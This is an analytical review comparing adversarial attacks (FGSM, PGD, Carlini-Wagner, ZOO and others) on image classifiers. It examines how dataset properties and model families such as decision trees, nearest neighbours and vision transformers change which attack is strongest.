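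PGD also ran with 100 random restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 10 on Restricted ImageNet. This difference probably mattered little for L2 attacks on the undefended ImageNet network, where going from one restart to ten lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point at any perturbation budget.

### The order on each dataset

The table covers only undefended networks and lists the strongest attack first. "Smallest change" ranks attacks from smallest to largest perturbation, except that attacks with very low success rates come last. Attacks other than the four standard ones appear only where they help rank one of the four. The table omits AttackBench because its ranking of PGD and Carlini-Wagner depends on which library implements them.

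| Test | Goal and measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Random target, smallest L-infinity change | Carlini-Wagner, BIM, FGSM | Carlini-Wagner, BIM, FGSM | Carlini-Wagner, BIM, FGSM |
| Carlini and Wagner | Easiest target or untargeted, smallest L-infinity change | Carlini-Wagner, BIM, FGSM | BIM, Carlini-Wagner, FGSM | Three-way tie |
| Zhao and colleagues | Random target, smallest L2 change | Carlini-Wagner, ten steps, one step | Carlini-Wagner, ten steps, one step | Carlini-Wagner, ten steps, one step |
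| Li and colleagues | Untargeted, accuracy at an L-infinity budget | PGD, FGSM | PGD, FGSM | Not tested |
| Hummel and colleagues | Untargeted, accuracy at an L-infinity budget | PGD, FGSM | Not tested | Not tested |
| Brendel and colleagues | Untargeted, smallest L2 change | Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, FGSM | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, FGSM | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, FGSM |
| Matyasko and Chau | Untargeted, average accuracy over five L2 budgets | PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool | PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool | PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner (reduced ImageNet) |
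| Chen and colleagues | Untargeted, success and L2 change | Carlini-Wagner, ZOO (almost tied) | Carlini-Wagner, ZOO | Carlini-Wagner, ZOO |
| Li and colleagues | Untargeted, accuracy after 500 iterations | Square Attack, ZOO | Square Attack, ZOO | Not tested |

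## How image size, pixel values and class count change the ranking

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in the number of values per image, how close those values are to black or white, the budget experimenters usually allow, and the number of classes. Because all of these change at once, comparing results across the three datasets can't show which difference matters. Experiments that use one set of images and change a single property give better evidence.

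### Many small changes on a large image

Suppose a network's score is linear, $w \cdot x$, and the L2 norm of its weights is fixed. Changing a single pixel value by $\epsilon$ can change the score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, and only if all the weight is on that value. A signed step changes all $d$ values by $\epsilon$, so the score changes by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| \;\le\; \epsilon \sqrt{d}\, \|w\|_2$$

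The limit for a signed step is $\sqrt{d}$ times the limit for a single value, which is 28 times on MNIST, 55 on CIFAR-10 and 518 on Inception-v3's inputs. A signed step reaches its limit when all the weights have the same size, and about 80% of it when the weights are normally distributed.

Larger images don't give L2 attacks this benefit. A perturbation of L2 length $r$ changes the score by at most $r\|w\|_2$, however many values the image has, so Carlini-Wagner and ZOO can do no more damage on a larger image with the same L2 length. FGSM and PGD can do more damage with the same L-infinity budget because their perturbations get longer in L2 as the image grows, not because they search better.

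Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that the average size of the weights stays the same as the number of inputs $d$ grows, so the effect of a signed step grows with $d$ itself. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this assumption. Training normally starts with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. A unit with $d$ inputs then has weights of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Their absolute values add up to about $\sqrt{d}$, while their L2 norm stays near 1.

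In a full network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights. To first order, its L1 norm determines how much an L-infinity attack can raise the loss, and its L2 norm does the same for an L2 attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the L1 norm grows as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, in a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of their layout. The proof covers untrained networks, but not residual networks such as ResNet, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past that layer.

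They also argue that an L2 budget should grow as $\sqrt{d}$, because a fixed budget allows less change per pixel as $d$ increases. With that scaling, larger images help L2 attacks just as much. The published L2 distances are not adjusted for image size.

Large images can also hurt Carlini-Wagner, because the length of Adam's first step grows as $\sqrt{d}$. This probably explains the attack's poor result in Matyasko and Chau's ImageNet test. Chen and colleagues cut the step size from 0.01 on the small datasets to 0.002 on Inception-v3, which shortens the first Carlini-Wagner step on a mid-grey image from an L2 norm of 2.6 to 0.52. Large images hurt ZOO by increasing the number of queries it needs.

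### Is dimension really the cause?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score $w \cdot x$ also grows with the input dimension $d$. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the change an attacker can make to the score stays in constant proportion to it.

Two linear classifiers, one trained on MNIST 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and the other on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200, both had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was equally visible at both sizes, even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

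Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, reach a similar conclusion for every possible classifier. They enlarge MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels, which multiplies the L2 norm of an image by $b$. They prove that every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within $\epsilon$ for at least a given share of a class if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within $b\epsilon$ for at least the same share. The best possible classifier is therefore equally robust at both sizes when the perturbation is measured relative to the L2 norm of the image.

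Shafahi and colleagues found that classifiers trained in the ordinary way became much easier to fool as the digit images were enlarged. But after adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool them doubled when the image width went from 28 to 56 pixels and doubled again from 56 to 112, as the theorem predicts.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They copied pixels to enlarge the images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side and trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters. A network could keep the L1 norm of its gradient constant by averaging each block of copies, but the trained networks didn't do this, and the norm grew as $\sqrt{d}$. PGD succeeded more often on larger images, although accuracy on unattacked images was the same at every size. Training on PGD examples weakened the effect, and strong enough training removed it.

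These results are compatible. Ordinarily trained networks become more vulnerable per pixel as images get larger, but this comes from the training and isn't inevitable. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier probably didn't show this effect because they penalised large weights (regularisation). They mention that less regularisation would have lowered the error rate.

Dimension can't explain the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. If it were the only difference, the L2 distance to an error would stay about the same under the first-order argument. But Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack needed perturbations eight times as long on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images to 56 by 56 pixels, or 3,136 values, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were still far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

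Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the images. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, so the digits occupy a small, simple part of the space of possible images, and in theory classes like this can be harder to attack. The experiment rules out dimension as the main cause, but it doesn't prove that complexity is, because photographs also differ from digits in colour and contrast.

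### Real photographs at several sizes

Enlarging a picture adds no detail, so an enlarged picture may be a poor substitute for a photograph that was large to begin with. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank large pictures of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, each at a single size. They ran PGD with a budget large enough not to limit the attack, stopped at the first error, and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to cause an error on 90% of the images.

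For the most robust network at each size, this figure was about 6 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 on the food pictures, and more than 20 times smaller on the AI-generated ones. The trend can reverse in L2. For an undefended ResNet-50 on food pictures, the typical change per value fell from 0.0037 to 0.0013, but the larger image has 39 times as many values, so the L2 norm of the perturbation rose from 0.41 to 0.91. Whether larger images are easier to attack therefore depends on the measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or network design.

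The study above tested only PGD, so it can't show whether image size changes the ranking. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool. They used L-infinity budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 on five datasets, each at three image sizes.

| Dataset | Sizes tested (pixels a side) | Most robust size, undefended |
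|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14, original, 56 | 14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14, original, 56 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16, 32, 64 | Resized networks were hard to train |
| CIFAR-100 | 16, 32, 64 | 32 |
| ImageNet | 56, 112, 224 | No trend |

On the two greyscale datasets, the smallest images were the most resistant to every attack, with one exception. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and shrinking them probably removed detail the network needed. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Zufelt couldn't get a network for resized images above 65% accuracy unless they started from one trained at the original size, so the CIFAR-10 results are a weak test. On ImageNet, every attack left at most 3.1% accuracy at every budget and size. Pan and Zufelt rightly drew no trend from this, because accuracies that low can barely differ between attacks.

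Image size affected the four attacks in broadly the same way, and there is no sign in this study that it reversed their order. The effect of size changed when Pan and Zufelt compressed or smoothed the images before classifying them. Accuracy was then often higher on larger images at small budgets, but it fell faster as the budget grew.

### Pixels that are already black or white

Most pixels in an MNIST image are at or near 0 or 1, because the digits are white strokes on a black background. This caused a problem for ZOO but not for the white-box attack.

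Under Carlini and Wagner's substitution, $x = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(u) + 1)$, a pixel one millionth above black has a slope of only about 0.000002 with respect to $u$. ZOO's nudge of 0.0001 to $u$ would change this pixel by $2 \times 10^{-10}$. That change is lost in 32-bit arithmetic because $\tanh(u)$ is very close to −1, where 32-bit numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. ZOO therefore submits the same image in both queries and estimates a slope of zero.

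The white-box attack computes the gradient from a formula instead of subtracting two results. The gradient is tiny but not zero, and Adam largely cancels its scale. The only effect is a slow start, because raising the same pixel to 0.1 means moving $u$ from −6.9 to −1.1, which takes about 580 steps of 0.01.

Chen and colleagues noticed the vanishing gradient estimates, so ZOO clips pixel values on MNIST instead of using tanh. They kept tanh on CIFAR-10, where few pixels are near the limits and the attack converged faster with it. They give no figures for ZOO with tanh on MNIST, but the arithmetic leaves little doubt that tanh makes the estimates vanish.

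Black and white pixels also weaken signed steps. A black pixel can't get darker, so clipping cancels the change if the gradient's sign is negative there. In an image of only black and white pixels, a signed step loses half its changes if positive and negative signs are equally common at pixels of each colour. It is still the best step against a two-class linear model, because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately and doesn't allow a larger change at one pixel to make up for a change lost at another.

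An L2 budget lets the attacker shift perturbation from one pixel value to another, so clipping wastes part of a single L2 step. Suppose two values have equal gradients, the budget is 0.1, and one value is already at its limit. The step assigns 0.071 to each, and clipping leaves a total perturbation of 0.071, although the attacker could have put the full 0.1 on the other value. PGD can use the leftover budget over its next few steps. The one-step L2 attack can't, so it should be at a particular disadvantage on MNIST, where many pixel values are already at a limit.

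Pan and Zufelt also varied contrast, retraining a network for each setting. At a budget of 2/255, undefended MNIST networks trained at half contrast were 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate under attack than the others. Under FGSM at 16/255, the gap was 33 points. Doubling the contrast raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 points at the smallest budget. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, higher contrast also mostly improved accuracy under attack, although doubling it sometimes reduced accuracy at 16/255.

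Contrast likely matters because it changes how large the budget $\epsilon$ is relative to the difference between a stroke and its background. Halving the contrast halves that difference, so the same $\epsilon$ covers twice as much of it. Doubling the contrast of pixels that are already black or white changes little, which fits the small gain on MNIST.

### Customary budgets

Experimenters usually allow an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The MNIST budget is nearly ten times that of CIFAR-10 and 19 times that of ImageNet, but a digit can still be recovered after a change this large. If every pixel is exactly 0 or 1, a change of up to 0.3 leaves black pixels at or below 0.3 and white ones at or above 0.7, so rounding each value would restore the digit. The same change to a photograph would destroy much of its shading.

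The table compares the L2 length of a full signed step at each budget, ignoring clipping, with the mean L2 norm of the perturbations found by Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack.

| Dataset | Budget | L2 norm of a full signed step | Carlini-Wagner's mean L2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4 | 1.36 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 10 |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3) | 0.016 | 8.1 | 0.32 | 25 |

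The customary ImageNet budget is the smallest per pixel but the largest relative to the distance an attack has to cover. FGSM always uses its full budget, so it is more likely to overshoot on ImageNet than on MNIST. This is a plausible cause of its weakness on larger images, though no experiment here isolates it.

Whether FGSM looks stronger on MNIST or CIFAR-10 can also depend on the budget. At the largest budgets Li and colleagues tested, 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, it looks much stronger on MNIST. With a budget of 0.02 on both datasets, it looks stronger on CIFAR-10, where it left Li's network with 50.9% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues.

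An unusual budget can also change the order of two attacks. In the substitute-network tests by Chen and colleagues, FGSM did much better than Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 when any wrong class would do. They gave FGSM a budget of 0.4, about 13 times the usual one, and attribute its better results to the extra noise. Before clipping, such a perturbation has an L2 norm of 22, against an average of 3 for Carlini-Wagner. On MNIST, with the same budget, FGSM succeeded more often than Carlini-Wagner when any wrong class would do (40.6% against 33.3%), but less often when the attack had to reach a chosen class (7.5% against 26.7%).

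Perturbation budgets with the same numerical value may not be equivalent across datasets. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Chowdhury (2025) ran FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ on convolutional networks for four datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under FGSM | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.22% | 65.87% | 24% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.27% | 60.45% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.19% | 49.32% | 37% |
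| ImageNet | 74.26% | 46.70% | 37% |

The order fits the idea that photographs are easier to attack than digits. The true gap may be wider than the table shows, because Chowdhury scaled the greyscale images to between 0 and 1 but standardised the colour ones, which normally means dividing by the standard deviation of the pixel values. If that deviation was about 0.2, as in Simon-Gabriel's CIFAR-10 experiments, and the attack worked on the standardised values, then a limit of 0.1 allowed a change of only about 0.02 on the colour images' original scale, compared with 0.1 for the greyscale images.

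The networks are also hard to compare with others. The MNIST network's accuracy was 86%, far below the 98% that small networks commonly reach. In Pan and Zufelt's ImageNet tests, FGSM with a budget of 2/255 (0.008) reduced accuracy to at most 3.1%. In Chowdhury's, accuracy under FGSM was still 46.7%, although the budget was larger under either interpretation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the datasets themselves.

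### Ten classes or a thousand

An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong class scores higher than the true one, so each additional class gives it another chance. Suppose the distance from an image to each wrong class were an independent random number between 0 and 1. The nearest wrong class would be 0.1 away on average with 9 wrong classes, and 0.001 away with 999. A targeted attack on a randomly chosen wrong class would have to cover 0.5 on average in both cases. Distances to real classes aren't independent, but ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so an image of a dog has many wrong classes nearby.

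Shafahi and colleagues give a geometric version of this argument. If a classifier divides the space of possible images among a thousand classes, at least one class gets no more than a thousandth of it, and points in a small region tend to be close to its edge. Their guarantee for L-infinity attacks is meaningful only when a class's region is about that small. It also assumes that the images are fairly spread out, which is not true of photographs.

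Reaching a chosen class in a single step gets harder for a different reason. The gradient of the target's cross-entropy loss is used to raise the target's logit and lower the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Most ImageNet classes start with a probability near zero, so they barely affect the gradient, and any of them may rise above the target after a large step. An attack with many steps recomputes the gradient each time, so its next step lowers the class that has risen. This would explain why FGSM almost never reached a random target on ImageNet, while BIM nearly always did.

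For attacks with many steps, targeting a specific class requires a moderately larger perturbation. With 10 to 30 classes, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted PGD needed 1.5 to 2 times the L2 norm of untargeted PGD, averaged over the targets, and at most about 2.5 times for the hardest target. The gap narrowed as image size increased for the seed and food pictures. For the AI-generated pictures, it narrowed at first, then widened again at 400 pixels.

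They also prove an upper limit on the extra distance, in which the number of classes has little influence. If each of $m$ classes occupies an equal share of the image space, the extra L2 distance is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{\pi}}$$

which gives 0.86 for 10 classes and 1.48 for 1,000. Both figures are larger than the whole perturbation that Carlini-Wagner needs on CIFAR-10, so the formula says nothing useful about actual distances there. The proof also assumes that no class is concentrated in a tiny part of the space, and their own measurements show that real image classes are.

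Class count is a plausible cause, but comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet can't confirm it because the image size and the network also change. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 is a better test, since CIFAR-100 has images of the same size and ten times as many classes. However, Pan and Zufelt's networks scored 94.77% on CIFAR-10 and 74.57% on CIFAR-100 before any attack, so a difference under attack could equally come from the weaker classifier or the extra classes.

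## How the model family changes the ranking

Nearly all the measurements so far come from neural networks. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner follow the model's gradient and ZOO estimates it, so their ranking depends on how that gradient behaves. The gradient of a two-class linear model points in the same direction for every image, a deep network's gradient changes with the image, and a decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

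### Linear models: one step is enough

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten zeros from ones and tested it on 2,115 MNIST digits. They ran PGD for 40 steps of 1/256 with an L-infinity budget of 8/256 (0.031). Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 72.96%, as errors rose from one to 572.

The last 32 of those steps did nothing. The gradient of a two-class linear model is the weights times a factor that never changes sign, so every step moves a given pixel value in the same direction. After eight steps the value reaches the edge of the budget, and the projection undoes any further change. A single FGSM step of 8/256 produces the same image, so it would also leave 72.96%.

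The attack lowers every image's margin by the same amount, $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, as long as no pixel value needs clipping. Accuracy under attack is then the share of test images with a margin larger than that. No other L-infinity attack can do better on a two-class linear model, so the 72.96% is the exact robust accuracy and not just an upper bound. The update rule Li and colleagues print doesn't clip values to the valid range, and if their program didn't either, accuracy on valid images may be somewhat higher.

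A linear support vector machine also classifies by a weighted sum, with weights chosen to leave a wide gap between the classes. FGSM and PGD tie here too. The usual training loss is $\max(0, 1 - m)$, where $m$ is the margin. It is flat for any image with a margin above 1, so neither attack can move such an image using this loss. If the attacks lower the margin directly instead, both take the best possible step. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, avoid the problem by moving the image straight towards the boundary, along the weight vector.

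On a linear model, a simple formula gives the smallest L2 perturbation, ignoring the limits on pixel values, so Carlini-Wagner's thousands of iterations add little. An attacker who sees only the model's scores doesn't need ZOO either. Two-class logistic regression on MNIST has 784 weights and one constant, and the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities is linear in all of them. If the scores are precise enough, the attacker can therefore recover the whole model with 785 well-chosen queries, fewer than ZOO uses in four iterations. The attacker can then run FGSM on any number of images without another query.

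Even labels alone can be enough. Papernot and colleagues had Amazon's machine-learning service train a classifier on all ten MNIST digits, and later found that the service used logistic regression. They trained a substitute on the labels it returned for 800 queries and ran FGSM on the substitute with a budget of 0.3. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the resulting images when the substitute was also logistic regression, and 87.44% when it was a neural network. With 6,400 queries the two substitutes did equally well. (With ten classes the tie between FGSM and PGD is no longer exact, because the signs of the gradient can change as the probabilities do.)

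### Decision trees: no slope to follow

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether pixel 300 is brighter than 0.5, and outputs the value stored at the end of the path. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, and boosted trees add up the scores of many trees. In all three, the output is constant within box-shaped regions of the image space and jumps at their edges.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.3, and the margin is 1 while the pixel is below 0.5 and −1 above it. Raising the pixel by 0.21 fools the model, but nothing in the immediate surroundings of 0.3 reveals this. The four attacks fail in slightly different ways:

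- FGSM takes the sign of zero and returns the original image.
- PGD's random start moves the image, but no useful step follows, so each restart is one random guess.
- Carlini-Wagner has only its distance term left, and that pulls the image back to the original.
- ZOO queries the model at 0.2999 and 0.3001, gets the same score twice, and estimates a slope of zero.

ZOO could get a non-zero slope estimate if a threshold happened to lie within 0.0001 of the pixel's value, but this should be very rare on MNIST. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a tree-building procedure that places each threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the training data. Ordinary image files store values in steps of 1/255, so the nearest possible threshold is about 0.002 away, 20 times ZOO's probe distance. If a probe did cross a threshold, dividing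 by 0.0002 would turn a jump of 0.1 into a slope of 500, which would not measure how far the pixel has to move.

Larger probes help. Averaging the score over random noise of size $\sigma$, as NES does, turns a jump of height $J$ at distance $t$ into a smooth slope of

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. For a threshold 0.1 away, this is practically zero with the noise of 0.001 that NES used on ImageNet, but 2.4$J$ with noise of 0.1. The price is that large noise crosses many thresholds at once, so each query says less about any one of them.

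An attack can also measure distance instead of score. The attack in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) needs only the model's labels. It moves in a chosen direction until the label changes, then finds the crossing point by binary search. The distance to that point usually changes smoothly with the direction, even when the score changes in steps. The attack can therefore estimate a slope from small changes of direction, much as ZOO does from small changes to pixels, and turn towards a shorter path.

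On boosted trees that classified 98.09% of MNIST digits correctly, this search found adversarial examples with a mean L2 norm of 0.61 after about 5,100 queries and 0.55 after 32,000. On a convolutional network, the same search reached 1.01 after 126,000 queries, and Carlini-Wagner reached 0.99. The trees were therefore easier to fool, although FGSM and Carlini-Wagner can't run on them.

### How close the tree attacks get

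For trees, the smallest perturbation can be computed exactly with a mixed-integer linear program, though this can be very slow. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) compares the results of several practical attacks on an MNIST model with 200 boosted trees per digit with this exact minimum.

| Attack | What it uses | Mean L-infinity | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
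| SignOPT | Labels | 0.195 | 1.20 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 0.117 | 1.45 |
| Cube | Scores | 0.056 | 0.310 |
| Leaf-tuple attack | The trees themselves | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| Exact minimum | The trees themselves | 0.014 | 0.043 |

SignOPT is a successor to the direction search of Cheng and colleagues, and HopSkipJump also works along the boundary. Cube is a random search similar to Square Attack. It moves a few pixel values to the edge of the budget and keeps the change if the margin falls. Zhang and colleagues' leaf-tuple attack starts from an image the model gets wrong and changes the path through one tree at a time. Each time, it chooses the change that brings the image closest to the original while keeping the label wrong. It took 0.24 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact L-infinity solution.

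Attacks that use more information about the trees do better, and the gaps between them are far larger than those between PGD and Carlini-Wagner on an undefended network. SignOPT's L2 perturbations were 28 times as long as necessary. Zhang and colleagues explain that the boundary of a tree model is full of corners. An attack that moves along the boundary gets stuck where every short move makes the perturbation longer, even if a much closer misclassified input lies just past the next corner. The ranking of the two label-only attacks also depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation.

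Label-only figures for trees are therefore suspect. *Robust Decision Trees* reports that the search by Cheng and colleagues found distances comparable to the exact ones, but in its own results for boosted trees that separate 2s from 6s, the search averaged an L-infinity distance of 0.168 and the exact minimum was 0.064. Zhang and colleagues found an exact minimum of 0.065 for the same task, so the models were probably very similar, yet SignOPT averaged 0.480.

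The exact L-infinity minimum for all ten digits is 0.014, less than four grey levels, whereas Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L-infinity attack needed 0.13 on their MNIST network. The tree model's minimum is probably so small because ordinary tree training picks the threshold that best separates the training images and ignores how close those images are to it. Someone who tested only with FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and ZOO would report full accuracy for a model that a barely visible change can fool.

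Attacking through a substitute model takes less work. Papernot and colleagues ran FGSM on logistic regression with a perturbation budget of 0.25, and a decision tree then misclassified 87.42% of the images. The substitute had learned the same task from the same digits, but it hadn't been trained to imitate the tree. Networks trained to copy the tree's labels matched it on at most 63% of test images. But 0.25 is a large change to make to every pixel, and it will send a tree down many wrong branches whichever pixels are raised or lowered. Without a comparison against random noise of the same size, it's hard to tell how much of the error comes from using the gradient.

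### Nearest neighbours: a hidden gradient

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares an image with all its training images and takes a vote among the $k$ closest. Its label is also constant within regions, so FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and ZOO all get a slope of zero from its output. However, the distances behind the vote are smooth. With $k = 1$, let $a$ be the closest training image of the true class and $b$ the closest of any other class. The natural margin is

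$$m(x) = \|x-b\|_2^2 - \|x-a\|_2^2, \qquad \nabla_x m = 2(a-b)$$

The classifier is linear, with a constant gradient, until a different training image becomes the closest in its class. Within that region, the boundary is $m/(2\|a-b\|_2)$ away. An attacker who has the training images can follow this gradient, but one who sees only the vote cannot.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, built such an attack on the Carlini-Wagner template. They keep the squared length of the perturbation, the search for $c$ and the change of variables, but replace the hinge on logits with a hinge on distances to a few "guide" images:

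$$\sum_i \max\big(w_i(\|\tilde x_i - (x+\delta)\|_2^2 - \eta^2) + \Delta,\; 0\big) + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour and $\Delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents ties. For a guide $\tilde x_i$ from a wrong class, $w_i$ is 1 and the term pulls the image to within $\eta$ of the guide. For a guide from the true class, $w_i$ is −1 and the term pushes the image away. Unlike its earlier version, the attack picks new guides and updates $\eta$ as the image moves.

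They tested it on MNIST 3s and 5s, with 1,000 training images of each. The competing method, by Yang and colleagues, solves a separate geometric problem for each region with the wrong label. It is exact for $k = 1$, but for larger $k$ there are too many regions to check, so it searches only those nearby.

| Neighbours | Region search: mean L2 | Time | Gradient attack: mean L2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
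| 1 | 2.48 | 30 hours (2 with a shortcut) | 2.75 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 2.99 | 11 hours | 2.97 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 3.25 | 44 hours | 3.09 | 5 minutes |

The ranking of the two attacks depends on $k$, the number of neighbours. The region search is stronger with one neighbour, while the gradient attack is slightly stronger with three and more clearly so with five. Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier attack, which used a sigmoid and fixed guides, needed a perturbation of 3.43 with one neighbour. A smooth approximation of the vote therefore gives the attacker a gradient, but a poor approximation can make the model look almost 40% more robust than it is.

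These distances are well above the 0.99 that Carlini-Wagner needed on Cheng and colleagues' convolutional network. The task may explain part of the difference, since an image of a 3 can be misclassified here as only one other class.

Other researchers take the gradient from a neural network. In *AdvKnn*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) train a small network block to reproduce the classifier's output and attack through it. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) runs FGSM on substitute models trained on the target's output labels. The approach suits nearest neighbours better than trees. In Papernot and colleagues' copying experiments, networks agreed with a nearest-neighbour classifier on up to 86% of test digits.

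### Deep networks: why recomputing the gradient pays

On a deep network every attack has a gradient to work with, but it goes out of date as the image moves. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin at the original image, and let $\kappa$ measure how strongly the margin curves back upwards along the FGSM direction. After a single step of size $\epsilon$ the margin is roughly

$$m(\epsilon) \approx m - \epsilon \|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,\epsilon^2$$

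where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. The margin is lowest at $\epsilon = \|g\|_1/\kappa$, and by twice that distance the step has achieved nothing. The largest reduction available is $\|g\|_1^2/(2\kappa)$. If the original margin is larger than this, one step along this direction fails at every budget. In the one-pixel example used to explain overshooting, the slope was 1 and the curvature 1.8, so the limit was 0.28. The margin there was 0.2, and FGSM could succeed with the right budget. With a margin of 0.3 it never could.

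An attack with many steps avoids this limit because it can change direction between steps. This would explain why, in Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FGSM's results hardly improved when the budget tripled, while nearly all of PGD's attacks succeeded. In a ReLU network, the curvature comes from units switching on or off, so $\kappa$ is an average over many small kinks. A deeper network has more places where units can switch, but depth alone doesn't necessarily make the kinks larger.

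Very confident outputs can hinder FGSM even when the cross-entropy gradient doesn't round to zero. The gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, and confident outputs usually have large gaps between the logits, so one wrong class can dominate. For the photograph with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, "dog" gets 95% of the weight. With logits ten times as large, it gets practically all of it. FGSM then uses its whole perturbation budget to push the image towards "dog", even if "truck" would have been easier to reach. PGD can switch to "truck" partway through if the logit for "truck" overtakes the one for "dog".

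### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and at each layer updates each patch using information from all the others. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, ran the same untargeted attacks on both types of model. They used 1,000 correctly classified images per test, with L-infinity budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.062 on ImageNet.

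No network kept more than 1.9% accuracy on any dataset under PGD, and Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 0.0% in every case. Results under FGSM varied far more, and the table shows accuracy under that attack. ViT stands for vision transformer, and BiT models are convolutional networks that, like these transformers, were first trained on a much larger image collection.

| Network | Kind | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
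|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | Transformer | 39.5% | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| ViT-L-16 (larger) | Transformer | 56.3% | 33.0% | 27.9% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | Convolutional | 66.0% | 36.0% | 28.7% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 (larger) | Convolutional | 85.2% | 1.2% | Not tested |
| BiT-M-R152x4 (largest) | Convolutional | Not tested | Not tested | 60.9% |
| ResNet-56 | Convolutional | 23.0% | 6.0% | Not tested |
| ResNet-164 (larger) | Convolutional | 29.0% | 7.6% | Not tested |
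| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | Not tested | Not tested | 11.8% |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | Convolutional | Not tested | Not tested | 18.1% |

PGD beats FGSM on every network here, but the size of the gap depends on the architecture. PGD took 20 steps, each a twentieth of the perturbation budget, and according to the published formula it started at the original image. If the signs of the gradient had stayed the same throughout, PGD would have ended at the same image as FGSM. It can do better only by changing direction or by stopping before it overshoots, and neither would help if the loss were linear. On BiT-M-R101x3, PGD's advantage was 85 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

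On CIFAR-10 the gap is smallest for the ResNets, largest for the BiT models, and in between for the transformers, so it doesn't separate transformers from convolutional networks. Size and pretraining may matter more, since the larger network in each pair usually held up better against FGSM. But these properties vary together in the test, so it can't separate their effects. Someone who tested only with FGSM would conclude that large BiT models are fairly robust and ResNets are not, but Auto-PGD shows no difference between them.

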